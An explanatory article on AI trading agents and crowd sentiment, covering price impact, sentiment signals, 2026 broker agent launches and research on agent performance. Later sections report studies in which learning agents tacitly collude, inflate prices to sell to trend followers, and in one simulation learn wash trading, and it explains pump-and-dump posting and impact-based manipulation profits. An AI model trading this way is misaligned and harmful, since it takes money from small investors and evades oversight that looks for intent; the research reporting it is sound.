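# AI trading agents that exploit or manipulate crowd sentiment

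## What crowd sentiment and AI trading agents are

Crowd sentiment is how optimistic or pessimistic a large group of investors is about an asset, beyond what the facts about its value justify. A trading agent is software that chooses and places trades towards a goal without a human approving each one. Programs have traded on fixed rules for decades, and people have spread false rumours about shares for far longer. Software that works out its own way of making money is newer, as is software that reads and writes ordinary language. Since 2026 several brokers have let ordinary customers connect such software to real accounts. The software can profit from a crowd's mistakes, but it can also enlarge or cause them, and the law does not treat all three the same way.

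### How orders make a price

Buyers and sellers of a share send orders to an exchange, which keeps a list of the orders still waiting, called the order book. A trade happens when someone accepts the best offer on the other side of the book. A share has no official price, so the price on a screen is usually just the price of the latest trade.

Suppose a careful look at the profits and prospects of Tellwick, an invented company that makes parts for electric bicycles, values its shares at about $10 each. Sellers are offering 200 shares at $10.00, 300 at $10.05 and 500 at $10.20. Someone who wants 600 shares at once has to buy everything at the two lower prices and another 100 shares at $10.20. The buyer pays $6,035, or about $10.06 a share, and the latest trade price is now $10.20. The order raised the price even though nothing about Tellwick changed. Traders use the term price impact for how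 far a trade moves the price against the person making it. Price impact is slight for a giant company, where thousands of shares are available at every price, and large for a small company or an obscure cryptocurrency, which makes the prices of small assets the cheapest to move.

Short selling is the usual way to bet that a share's price will fall. The trader borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender. Shorting 1,000 Tellwick shares at $13 and buying them back at $10.50 earns $2,500, less the lender's fee. If the price rises to $20, the trader loses $7,000 plus the fee. A short seller's potential loss is unlimited because a share price has no upper limit, whereas someone who buys shares with their own money can lose only what they paid.

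### Why mood can move a price away from value

Suppose a rumour goes round an investors' forum that a large manufacturer is about to order Tellwick's parts, and excited buyers take the share to $13. In principle, traders who know better should sell it short until it is back near $10, and often they do. But they have to find shares to borrow, pay for the loan, and stay solvent until the crowd changes its mind. When the price rises, the broker demands more collateral, so a short seller who is right about the value can still go broke by betting three months too early. Well-informed traders therefore bet less than the gap between price and value seems to justify. Some even buy the share, hoping to sell before everyone else does.

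Other people, called positive-feedback investors, buy simply because the price has gone up and sell after it falls. Each purchase gives the next such investor a reason to buy. This tends to end when indisputable facts come out, such as a quarterly report with no large order in it, which may take days or years.

Much of the subject depends on the fact that the $10 is an estimate. The rumour might be true, in which case the crowd was right early and the short sellers were wrong. It is hard to know at the time whether the rumour is true.

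Traders who want to act on the crowd's mood measure it with a sentiment signal, a number computed from posts, news, searches or order flow. A crude signal subtracts the number of gloomy posts from the number of hopeful ones and divides by the total number of posts. If 400 posts mention Tellwick in a day, 260 of them hopeful, 60 gloomy and the rest neither, the signal is (260 − 60) / 400 = 0.5. If the usual level is 0.1, the crowd seems much more hopeful than normal. A high signal alone doesn't show that the crowd is mistaken, since good news also makes people hopeful. The signal also can't distinguish 260 hopeful people from one person with 260 accounts.

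Consumers can now buy signals of this kind. In September, the US retail broker Robinhood (2026) announced paid data feeds for its customers' agents. One costs $8 a month and tracks "emerging narratives from social chatter" across thousands of US stocks. Another, from the exchange operator Nasdaq, costs $10 a month and estimates investor sentiment from trading in shares and options.

### Two kinds of trading agent

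Older trading programs follow rules that people wrote, such as "sell if the price falls 5% below its 30-day average". In their research survey, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "agentic" for systems in which a person sets the overall aim and the software monitors the market, adapts its strategy to changing conditions and controls its own risk. The two designs that matter most here acquire their behaviour in different ways.

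Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which a program learns the actions that earn the most reward. What it learns is a policy, a rule that turns whatever the program observes into an action. Aldridge and colleagues give the standard objective, which is to find the policy π that makes

E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

as large as possible. R is the reward at each step, γ is a discount factor (normally a little below 1, so that early rewards count for more than late ones), and E means the average over the ways the market might turn out. In trading, the reward is often the return divided by the volatility, that is, by how widely the price has been swinging. A gain of 1% scores 0.5 when volatility is 2% and only 0.25 when it is 4%, which teaches the agent to hold less when the market is rough.

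An RL agent for Tellwick might be given the last 30 days of prices and the sentiment signal above. It starts by trading more or less at random in a simulated market. After many thousands of rounds, it may learn to sell whenever the signal passes 0.4, because doing so was profitable. Nobody wrote that rule, and its developers may not know the agent follows it. The objective also doesn't specify where the profit should come from. If the simulated market includes investors who chase rising prices, an agent whose trades move the price may learn that starting a rise earns more than waiting for one.

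A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on text that can read news, write posts and, when connected to tools, place orders. It can start trading from a written instruction, without being trained on profits. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, describe the general form of an LLM trading agent. Each day the agent receives a market snapshot (prices, volume and some technical indicators) and text from news, social media, company fundamentals and sometimes analysts. It returns a decision to buy, sell or hold, a number of shares, a price at which to take profits, and a price at which to sell to limit the loss. Given a report of a new order for Tellwick, it might decide to buy 150 shares, take profits at $11.50, and limit the loss by selling at $9.40.

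Such an agent can be very simple. Wang and Saxena built one for their experiments with about 130 lines of code around a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, which they instructed to follow trends. They argue that this is the realistic set-up for retail traders, because more elaborate designs take minutes to make each decision, and by then the advantage from the news is gone.

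The elaborate designs do show how sentiment enters the decision, though. Aldridge and colleagues describe FinMem, which gives the agent a trading personality with a set tolerance for risk and a layered memory that keeps daily news in a shallow layer and quarterly reports in a more lasting one. FS-ReasoningAgent, also in their survey, uses one sub-agent for facts, such as price indicators and factual news, and another for opinion and market mood. A separate agent makes the trade, and another reviews the results and adjusts how much weight facts and mood get next time. If mood has lately been driving prices, an agent built this way could learn to give it more weight.

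The two kinds overlap, since developers can also train an LLM by reinforcement. The distinction is still useful because an RL agent that takes only numbers as input can affect a crowd only by trading, whereas an LLM agent with access to a social media account can also post messages.

### Three behaviours on one stock

Go back to Tellwick, worth about $10, and consider three ways an agent could make money from the crowd around it.

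In the simplest, the agent trades against a mistake that the crowd has already made. Excited buyers have taken the share to $13 on the rumour. The agent finds nothing in the company's filings to support it, sells short at $13 and buys back at $10.50 when the excitement fades. This is ordinary speculation, and most economists would call it useful, because the agent's selling pushes the price back towards value. Robinhood offers something close to it. Among the suggested uses in its launch statement, Robinhood (2026) described an agent that buys "oversold" stocks automatically and sells them when they return to their average. (A past average is not the same thing as value, so the strategy can go wrong when a share has fallen for good reason.)

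An agent can also enlarge the mistake. For example, it buys at $10, and its own price impact raises the share price to $11. Positive-feedback investors respond to the rise by buying, which pushes the price to $13, where the agent sells to them. The agent profits only if these investors buy enough to absorb its shares, since selling has a price impact too. The agent has told nobody anything false and has put real money at risk, yet the people who bought at $13 own something worth $10. Traders commonly join a rise that is already under way, but distorting a price through buying and selling alone is trade-based manipulation. The orders can look identical in both cases, so the distinction can depend largely on the trader's intent, which is hard to attribute to a policy learned by trial and error.

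Finally, the agent can create the mistake. It buys at $10, publishes false posts saying that the large manufacturer has signed a contract, and sells at $13 to those who believe them. This is a pump and dump, which means buying an asset, promoting it with false or exaggerated claims, and selling to people who believe the claims. It is the classic offence in this field and the clearest case of information-based manipulation, the practice of distorting a price by spreading false or misleading information. The agent can also do the reverse, selling the asset short and then spreading false bad news.

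All three can look the same on a price chart, with the price rising from $10 to $13 and then falling back. They differ in when the agent bought and sold, and in whether it had any role in the posts.

### How far agents have spread by the end of 2026

Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own AI agents on 27 May 2026. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use outside tools and data. At first, agents could trade only shares, and only with money the customer had moved into a separate account. Robinhood warned in its launch statement that an agent may place orders without the customer's "direct input on each transaction", and that the company does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents.

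That version suited people comfortable with the technology. In late September Robinhood announced agents inside its ordinary app, running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that roughly 29 million customers would have access and described Robinhood as the first to offer a nontechnical trading agent to so large a customer base. By then, a little over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents. Roberts also wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but the figure in Robinhood's own announcement is for uses of its tools, which include price lookups. That is about 200 uses a day per account, which sounds much more like software checking the market than like trading.

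The money involved is still small. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on Robinhood's October earnings call that customers held more than $250 million in agent accounts, according to a transcript from the Chinese financial site 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. If the number of accounts had not grown since September, the average account held around $1,700. Tenev also said use and trading were accelerating.

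Some of this activity falls outside the definition of a trading agent given at the start. Robinhood's in-app version requires the customer to approve each trade by default, and until the customer turns that setting off, the software is closer to an adviser that prepares orders. Other brokers have different approval rules, and at least one has changed its rules quickly. When Interactive Brokers (2026) connected its accounts to Anthropic's Claude on 1 June, it promised that the client would approve every trade. Less than five months later, Interactive Brokers (2026) introduced "autonomous trading", which lets eligible clients have a connected AI monitor more than 75,000 listed stocks, options and funds and trade on criteria the client has set. Bulusu (2026) reported in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface* that these orders no longer need individual approval.

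Public.com, another US retail broker, also lets customers connect their own agents, as do eToro and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to Roberts. Crypto markets suit such software because they never close and have long been open to customers' trading programs. PrimeXBT, which offers crypto futures, connected ChatGPT and Claude to its accounts in November but still requires the trader to confirm each order. Charles Schwab has been even more careful, beginning a limited trial in October with a single AI model that EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes as unable to move client funds.

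All of these are LLM products for retail customers. They are a poor guide to how much RL trading goes on, because professional firms have strong reasons to keep their methods secret. The retail launches still matter because, as Roberts suggests, agents might move into or out of an asset together. This is speculation so far, but Wang and Saxena point to a plausible cause, which is that many agents read the same feeds and work from nearly identical instructions. Such agents would be part of the crowd, and others could exploit their sentiment.

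## Profiting from predictable mistakes in crowd sentiment

To profit from a crowd's excitement, a trader needs evidence of what prices tend to do after excitement of that kind, and the expected move has to be larger than the cost of trading on it. Researchers have found such price patterns, mostly in small stocks, but the AI agents whose results are public have so far been poor at exploiting them.

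### From posts to a position

Suppose an agent follows Tellwick, the invented maker of bicycle parts. It collects the day's posts about the company and scores each one as hopeful, gloomy or neither. The oldest method counts words from a list. An LLM can read the whole post instead, which helps with sarcasm and with phrases like "a smaller loss than feared". The agent then combines the scores, for example into the crude signal described earlier:

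S = (P − N) / T

Here P, N and T are the numbers of hopeful posts, gloomy posts and all posts. For Tellwick, S was 0.5.

Working systems are usually more selective about what they count. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes software that groups headlines about the same event into one story and scores each story from −1 to 1. The software gives more weight to recent stories and to those confirmed by a regulatory filing, the company itself or two independent outlets.

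Some stocks always attract cheerful posts, so the agent compares S with the stock's usual level, m. It divides the difference by the standard deviation, s, which measures how much the signal normally varies from day to day:

z = (S − m) / s

With Tellwick's usual level of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.16, z is 2.5, which is very high. The agent now has to predict how the price will move, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. A simple model sets the expected return to b × z, with b estimated from past data. A positive b means prices tend to keep moving in the crowd's direction (a continuation), and a negative b means they tend to turn back (a reversal). Suppose that for small stocks like this one, b has been −0.8% over the following week. The agent then expects a 2% fall and sells short 1,000 shares at $13, a $13,000 position.

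An average fall of 2% is much smaller than the drop from $13 to $10.50 in the earlier example, because the average includes all the times when the crowd was right. Trading costs matter a great deal when the average fall is this small.

| | Loan fee of 40% a year | Loan fee of 80% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, 2% of $13,000 | $260 | $260 |
| Selling and buying back, 0.4% each way | −$104 | −$104 |
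| Borrowing the shares for seven days | −$100 | −$199 |
| Expected profit | $56 | −$43 |

Both columns use the same signal and forecast. The fee to borrow a share tends to rise when many people want to short it, so the trade can become unprofitable just when the crowd looks most mistaken.

Large stocks are cheaper to trade, but their sentiment signals are weaker. Wang had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judge the tone of headlines about 56 large US companies. The tone predicted the next day's returns very slightly. But 82% of the top-ranked stocks changed every day, so following the ranking would have required constant trading. A cost of 2.7 basis points (0.027%) on each purchase and sale would have wiped out the gain.

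A backtest can also easily show a profit that no trader could have made. One of Wang's test rules buys a stock after good earnings news and shorts it after bad news. On 2026 data, it earned 32 basis points a trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 6.7 basis points when the test used the minute of publication and traded at the next market open. Many companies report just after the market closes at 4 p.m., so the first version was trading at 4 p.m. on news published a few minutes later. Any claim that a sentiment signal is profitable depends on getting this timing right.

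### Evidence that crowds err predictably

The modern research goes back to two papers of the 2000s. In 2006, Baker and Wurgler built a sentiment index from market data, such as the number of companies going public and how far their shares rose on the first day. After periods of high sentiment, the stocks that are hardest to value, including those of small, young or unprofitable companies, earned relatively low returns. In 2007, Tetlock measured the pessimism of a daily *Wall Street Journal* column about the market. High pessimism preceded falls in share prices that later reversed.

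The evidence on small investors is more direct. In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021) tracked how many Robinhood customers held each stock between May 2018 and August 2020. For each day they selected the 0.5% of stocks whose number of holders had grown fastest, which gave 4,884 episodes of heavy buying. The stocks rose 14% on average that day, then lost 4.7% relative to the market over the next 20 trading days, with most of the loss in the first five.

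Heavier buying preceded larger losses. When the number of holders grew by at least 10% in a day, the average loss over the following month was 1.8%. When it grew by at least 750%, the average loss was 19.6%, although only 45 episodes were that extreme. The pattern held only for companies worth less than $1 billion, as one would expect if the customers' own buying had pushed the prices up.

Robinhood's app was partly the cause. It listed the 20 stocks with the largest price moves that day, leaving out companies worth less than $300 million. Customers bought stocks just above that cutoff more heavily than similar stocks just below it. A trader trying to predict the crowd's next mistake may therefore learn as much from what trading apps show people as from what people write.

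Small investors are not always wrong. Barber and colleagues found that Robinhood customers as a whole did about as well as standard benchmarks predict. An agent could have profited by betting against them during particular episodes, but doing so every day would have earned roughly nothing before costs.

Investment advice on social media is a similar mixture of good and bad. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) studied 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people on StockTwits, a network for discussing shares. It used a statistical model to separate skill from luck and measured abnormal returns, which are returns beyond what the risk taken would explain. About 28% of the posters gave good advice, worth up to 2.6% a month, while 17% had no skill either way. Following the remaining 55% lost 2.3% a month.

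The bad advisers also had more followers. They posted more often, chased recent price rises and were most active around price peaks, while the skilled minority tended to disagree with the prevailing mood. In an earlier version of the paper, Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues (2023) reported that trading against the crowd earned 1.2% a month on data not used to design the strategy. A loan fee like Tellwick's, at 40% a year, comes to more than 3% a month, so such a strategy would have to stick to stocks that are cheap to borrow.

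This also explains why researchers disagree about the sign of b. An earlier study by Cookson, Lu and others found that average sentiment on social media predicts gains. Kakhbod and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all posters, but the opposite result for the most visible posters once they separated them from the skilled ones. A signal that adds up all posts therefore mixes groups whose optimism predicts opposite outcomes.

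Crowd sentiment about very large companies may contain no predictable mistakes to profit from. Wang tested a word-list news score on 56 large stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The score's rank correlation with returns over the next five days was 0.004, where 1 would mean it ranked the stocks perfectly and 0 would mean it didn't help to rank them. This fits Barber and colleagues' finding that the effect vanishes for companies above $1 billion.

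### How well LLM agents do it

Wang's main experiment tested six LLMs over those three periods, in 91 runs total. Wang measured each run's alpha, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio would have earned from its exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks. No run had a statistically significant alpha. The average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

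All five models that traded actively preferred the stocks with the most positive news, even though good news did not predict returns. Wang then reran two of the models without headlines, and again with headlines about the wrong companies. Neither change measurably affected their returns. The agents therefore seem to have followed crowd sentiment rather than exploited it, with no measurable gain.

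The largest models tested were mid-size commercial ones, and the instructions suggested no trading style, so a stronger model told to look for small stocks that investors are overexcited about might do better. Wang also found that the agents followed explicit rules reliably. An instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut the share of one model's portfolio in stocks by 30 percentage points on average. A person who already has a profitable signal could therefore probably use an LLM to trade on it.

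Agents trading real money have not done well either. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) reported on two fleets of agents built by their own laboratory. In the first, 3,505 customer accounts traded 12 memecoins, tokens with no business behind them whose prices depend almost entirely on attention. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit over 21 days. This was partly because of a 2.3% fee on every trade, which brought the cost of buying and then selling to about 4.6%.

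All the accounts in that fleet ran the same model, and on 1 March, 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. Of the launch-day buyers who still held the token when Barton and colleagues checked, 89% were losing money.

The second fleet traded crypto futures from June 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so it may overstate how well retail traders do. But the simulation left out some real costs, and the agents' results would probably have been worse with those included.

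Like Robinhood's customers, these agents also favored the assets their software displayed. It listed the day's top three gainers, and the agents chose the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed. An LLM may show this bias even if it was trained on a great deal of writing about investors' biases.

*Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes an agent that made 13.5% on Tesla in a trading contest between 11 May and 26 June, while holding the share lost 14.7%. It finished first among the agents entered. However, the result covers one stock over less than seven weeks, and an agent could finish first by luck.

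A better-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the US laboratory Nof1. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), it gives leading models real money to trade without human help and publishes their gains and losses. Live trading rules out the timing error described above, because the models cannot see future news. But a live contest cannot be rerun over the same days, and luck is a large part of any single result. In Wang's tests, pairs of runs that used the same model over the same period and differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

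Crypto projects that advertise AI investment agents are weaker evidence still, because it is often unclear whether an AI is trading at all. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined ten such projects in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* and found only three that actively traded pooled money. The researchers could not tell whether software or a person had started each trade, even where the wallets were public.

The funds of the 11 projects examined were together $34.3 million in profit, while the 925,323 wallets that held the projects' own tokens had lost $191.7 million. The holders lost money because the tokens fell by an average of 93% from their peaks, not because agents took it from small investors by clever trading. If anything, the episode shows how excited a crowd can become about AI agents.

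### What an agent can learn from prices

An agent trained by reinforcement learning might do better, since it learns from profits. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) tested this in a simulated market based on ten large US stocks. Part of the demand for each stock came from sentiment and other influences that the company's characteristics could not explain, and this part tended to drift back towards normal. An agent that detected it in the price could profit from the reversal. The agents started with no model of how the market worked. They learned by choosing how much of their wealth to hold in a stock and adjusting based on the return.

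The benchmark was a perfectly rational trader who knew how prices formed. The agents learned the right general behaviour, buying more when the signals pointed to higher returns and holding back when their own orders would move the price. A single agent with wealth equal to 1% of the company's value earned about 3.7% per period, compared with 4.6% for the rational trader.

Five agents with a combined 10% did much worse, losing about 1.8% per period, whereas rational traders in the same position would have gained 1.2%. Part of the problem was that all five were learning at once. Each agent's experimental trades moved the price, so the agents were learning from the effects of each other's experiments. An agent trained alongside rational traders earned about 2.8% more when it later faced the same opponents.

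*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which human investors have private information about what an asset is worth, while AI traders see only prices and learn from their profits. In the model, the most sophisticated humans always win because they have both their own information and what they can infer from prices. Naive humans, who use their own information but learn nothing from prices, lose to the AI only in a narrow range of conditions, where their information is neither very good nor very poor and there is little random trading.

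The condition about random trading matters because noise hides the information from which the AI learns. A noisier crowd is therefore not necessarily easier to exploit. If a high price is as likely to come from the crowd's buying as from good news, the AI can learn very little from it. An agent with a good sentiment signal might be able to tell the two causes apart, but the AI traders in this model have no such signal. The theory is therefore a better guide to agents that learn from prices alone than to agents that also read posts.

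### Why an edge shrinks as more agents use it

In the Tellwick trade with the cheaper loan, the agent expects to gain 26 cents a share and pay about 20 cents in costs. If each agent that shorts 1,000 shares lowers the price by 2 cents, then after three agents have done so, the next can sell only at $12.94 and expects to gain 20 cents, which barely covers its costs. Later agents have the same signal and are just as right about Tellwick, but there is no profit left after costs. When the agents all buy back their shares at the end of the week, they also drive up the price for one another.

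Dou and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their AI traders start with different strategies and settings, but all learn from the same prices and end up with the same trading rule. As the number of traders using that rule grows without limit, each trader's profit approaches zero. In simulations by Gufler and colleagues, crowding hurt even the perfectly rational trader, whose return fell from 4.6% per period in the least crowded markets to 1.2% in the most crowded.

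Other pressures also reduce these profits. A rush to borrow a share raises the loan fee, and faster traders act on news first. Wang found that an hour after a headline about a large company, the remaining price move was too small to measure. Traders can also lose access to data, as they did when Robinhood stopped publishing its customer counts in August 2020. Robinhood now sells a sentiment feed for $8 a month, but even if the feed is accurate, trading on such cheap and widely available data is unlikely to remain profitable for long.

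### Correcting prices or taking money from small investors

Defenders of this kind of trading argue that it corrects prices, critics say that it moves money from small investors to machines, and the same trade can do both. When an agent makes $2,500 before costs by shorting Tellwick, the money comes from people who paid too much. Its selling also holds the price down a little, so other buyers overpay by less. The agent did not cause the buyers' mistake, and trading on public posts is generally lawful. It is harder to judge how much the trading corrects prices relative to what investors lose, and which investors bear the losses.

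In simulations by Gufler and colleagues, AI traders made prices more accurate on average, which supports the case for correction, but also more fragile under stress. Without AI traders, public information could predict about 13% of the variation in returns. With five agents holding a combined 10%, the figure fell to about 8%, and with rational traders it fell to about 5%. But in the five-agent market, prices fell further after a temporary wave of selling than they did without AI, because the agents took the drop as a sign of lasting weakness and did not buy enough.

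In real markets the correction is incomplete. Barber and colleagues found that short selling rose to several times the normal amount in stocks that Robinhood customers were rushing into, yet these stocks still went on to lose 4.7%. As a group, the customers lost about 4.3% per episode. Some of that money presumably went to the short sellers, but the study did not identify them or determine how many were machines.

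That makes the critics' claim plausible but unproven. Professional firms may well be running profitable agents in secret. Most retail agents with published results lost money, and a small investor who uses one could end up losing money to someone else's agent. The argument that agents correct mispricing also applies only to those that trade against the crowd's mistake. An agent that buys into the excitement, hoping to sell later at a higher price, can make the mispricing worse.

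Trading probably corrects crowd mistakes least in small companies' shares, where the mistakes are largest and most predictable. These shares are often expensive to borrow for short selling, and modest orders move their prices sharply, so an agent may do better not to trade even when it is right about the stock.

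## Moving prices to draw in trend-following investors

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989), in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation*, showed how informed speculators can destabilize a market. Economists had long argued that such speculators steady prices by trading against mispricing. But if positive-feedback investors will buy tomorrow because the price rose today, an informed speculator may profit by buying today, even above value. In simulated markets, some software that learns from its own trading profits has since ended up pushing prices up and down in much the same way.

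### Buying ahead of the followers

*Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing?* (Arnold and Brunner, 2012) restates the model in a simple form in which the speculators' news is always accurate. For example, a share with a starting value of $100 pays $100 at date 3, plus φ dollars if there has been good news, plus or minus a random amount that nobody can foresee.

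Informed speculators learn φ at date 1, and passive investors learn it at date 2. Both groups want α shares for every dollar by which they think the share is underpriced, and they sell short when they think it is overpriced. Positive-feedback investors ignore value and, at date 2, buy β shares for every dollar the price rose between dates 0 and 1.

Every share that one trader owns in this market is one that another has sold short, so total demand has to come to zero. At date 2 that means

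β(p₁ − p₀) + α(100 + φ − p₂) = 0

where p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the prices at each date. The speculators can work out at date 1 what the price will be at date 2, so they trade until the two prices are equal. Putting p₁ = p₂ = p and p₀ = 100 into the equation gives

p = 100 + αφ/(α − β)

If φ = 10, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the second term is 20, so good news worth $10 raises the price by $20.

| | Date 0 | Date 1 | Date 2 | Average payment at date 3 |
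|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without speculators | $100 | $100 | $110 | $110 |
| With speculators | $100 | $120 | $120 | $110 |

The date-1 price rises past $110 because speculators anticipate the feedback investors' buying. If it stopped at $110, the feedback investors would respond to the $10 rise by buying five shares, pushing the date-2 price to $115. Speculators who foresee this will pay up to $115 at date 1. But a $15 rise attracts more buying and lifts the date-2 price to $117.50, and so on. The process ends at $120, where the rise attracts just enough buying to make the date-2 price $120 as well.

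At date 2, the trend followers buy ten shares at $120 that are worth $110 on average, so their expected loss is $100. If speculators and passive investors are equally numerous, each group is short five shares by then and expects to gain $50 of that. The speculators' profit comes from shorting at $120, since they bought their early shares at $120 and sold them at the same price. Shorting more heavily would bring the price back to $110, but they don't do so because the payment at date 3 is still uncertain, and the extra $10 is their reward for bearing that risk.

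The overshoot depends heavily on how strongly the followers react. With β = 0.1, news worth $10 raises the price by about $11.11, and most traders would hardly notice the difference. With β = 0.8, the same news raises the price by $50. As β approaches α, the increase grows without limit.

The same thing happens in reverse after bad news. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation* (Kortian, 1995) describes speculators who sell far more than the news justifies, wait for the fall to set off further selling by trend-following investors, and then buy back cheaply.

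This is not quite manipulation. If φ is zero the price stays at $100, so the model explains how speculators enlarge a justified rise but not how anyone could start one from nothing. Each speculator is also too small to move the price alone, but all of them expect a high price tomorrow, and their combined buying raises the price today. They differ in this from a large agent whose own orders move the price, and from one that can also post about the share.

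### How the followers' timing changes the result

Arnold and Brunner found that one extra trading date can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the market stays open for another date before the share pays out, and the followers respond only to the most recent price change. Without speculators, the price goes to $110 when the passive investors hear the news and then to $115 when the followers react. With speculators, it goes to $110 at once and stays there.

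The followers now leave before the uncertain payment arrives, so the speculators can sell short to them at $110, knowing that the followers will sell the shares back at the same price one date later. Because that trade carries no risk, the speculators don't need a higher price to make it worthwhile, and their trading steadies the market.

The result is different if followers have longer memories and respond equally to every past rise. The price then climbs even without speculators, from $110 to $115, then $117.50, and on towards $120. Speculators move it to $120 in one step. On this reading, they only bring forward a rise that the followers would have caused anyway, and Arnold and Brunner think whether to call it a bubble is partly a semantic question.

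A trader who wants to exploit followers therefore needs to know how soon they will buy and how long they will hold, as well as how many there are. A learning agent could work these things out from its profits, without making the estimates that people would need.

### Agents that learn to inflate a price together

Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* describes two sets of experiments on this, both carried out with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. The experiments used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which the agent keeps a table of how much it expects to earn from each action in each situation. Suppose the table values buying 1,000 Tellwick shares after a price rise at $200, and the agent tries it and the result is worth $300. If new experience counts for 10%, the entry becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 300 = $210. As training goes on, the agent increasingly picks the action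 with the highest entry.

The simulated market contains a market maker who sets the price, noise traders who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and long-term investors who ignore news. The agents play the informed speculators, who receive news about the asset's value and decide how much to trade on it.

The earlier experiments were about collusion. When informed traders compete, their trades move the price and reduce one another's profits, so they would all earn more if everyone traded less aggressively. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that agents learned to do this without exchanging messages, even though each saw only the previous period's price.

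In markets with little noise, the agents avoided competing by using a price trigger. They traded modestly while the price stayed within a certain range and aggressively for a while if it left that range, which made cheating unprofitable. In very noisy markets, they held back because some early aggressive trades had turned out badly by chance, and all the agents had learned to avoid such trades. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At moderate levels of noise, neither mechanism worked and the agents competed.

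Colluding agents trade too little. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a 2025 working paper by the same three researchers, tests whether agents can learn to trade too much and then reverse. The agents in the collusion experiments were reactive and only adjusted to past outcomes, so this required a better learner. The newer agents use what Goldstein calls AI planning or "coupled Q-learning", which gives the algorithm some structure for anticipating how events will develop. This helps with actions such as buying ahead of trend followers, which cost money at first and are profitable only after others respond.

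Inflating a price together is harder than holding back together, even for agents that plan well. Suppose three agents have pushed Tellwick to $12, and they would earn the most in total by waiting until the followers take it to $13. Each agent can do a little better by selling just before the other two, so near the top each is tempted to abandon a plan that suited all of them at the start. Punishment is also weak, because by the time the others see the price fall and realize that one agent sold early, that agent already has the money, and they can only refuse to cooperate next time.

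Goldstein reports that when the asset's value rose, the planning agents bought more than the news justified and pushed the price well above the new value. They then sold until the price fell back to that value. They profited during both the rise and the fall, at the expense of trend-following investors. The reactive agents did not behave this way. A mechanism similar to the price trigger in the collusion experiments kept the planning agents coordinated, though Goldstein says that sustaining the pattern took more than that.

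The agents had no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate except through the price. This is a problem for regulators, who usually look for communication or intent when they suspect traders of working together. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that informed AI speculators "could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors".

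Goldstein describes the path of prices and trades but gives no profit figures, so it is hard to tell how attractive the strategy would be after costs. The De Long model allows a rough estimate. When feedback is weak, the price overshoots by about $1 on $10 of news, and several agents would have to share any profit from that. The strategy would therefore probably be used mainly where there are many trend followers and they react strongly.

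### Profits that come from price impact alone

An agent can sometimes make money by moving a price even if no other investors follow, depending on how price impact grows with order size. Suppose that buying 100 shares of Tellwick raises its price by 10 cents, and that impact grows with the square root of order size, so an order nine times as large moves the price only three times as far. An agent that buys 100 shares nine times raises the price from $10.00 to $10.90. Even if it pays the raised price each time, it pays an average of $10.50 per share. It then sells all 900 shares at once, which lowers the price by 30 cents to $10.60. If it receives that price for every share, it makes a profit of $90.

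Under linear impact, the sale would lower the price by the full 90 cents. The agent would then sell at $10.00 and lose $450.

Studies of real trades usually find that impact grows more slowly than order size. But the example also assumes that each purchase raises the price permanently. If the price slipped back a few cents between purchases, the profit would disappear. Two papers from July 2026 put learning agents into markets where impact grows more slowly than order size.

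In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated one large agent among 20,000 small investors. Most of the small investors follow a herding rule, which makes them more likely to buy the more the price has risen over the past five days. After a 5% rise, each of these investors has about a 57% chance of buying rather than selling. The agent is a small neural network with 530 adjustable numbers. The researchers trained it by evolutionary search, a relative of reinforcement learning. In each of 800 rounds, the search tried 40 versions of the network and shifted the next 40 towards those that had earned the most.

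The trained agent completed between 8 and 11 cycles of the same strategy in 2,000 trading days. In each cycle, it bought for about 26 days, then spent about 38 days pushing the price up by buying and selling at the same time (wash trading, which is illegal in most markets). It then sold gradually over about 130 days and let the price settle for another 28.

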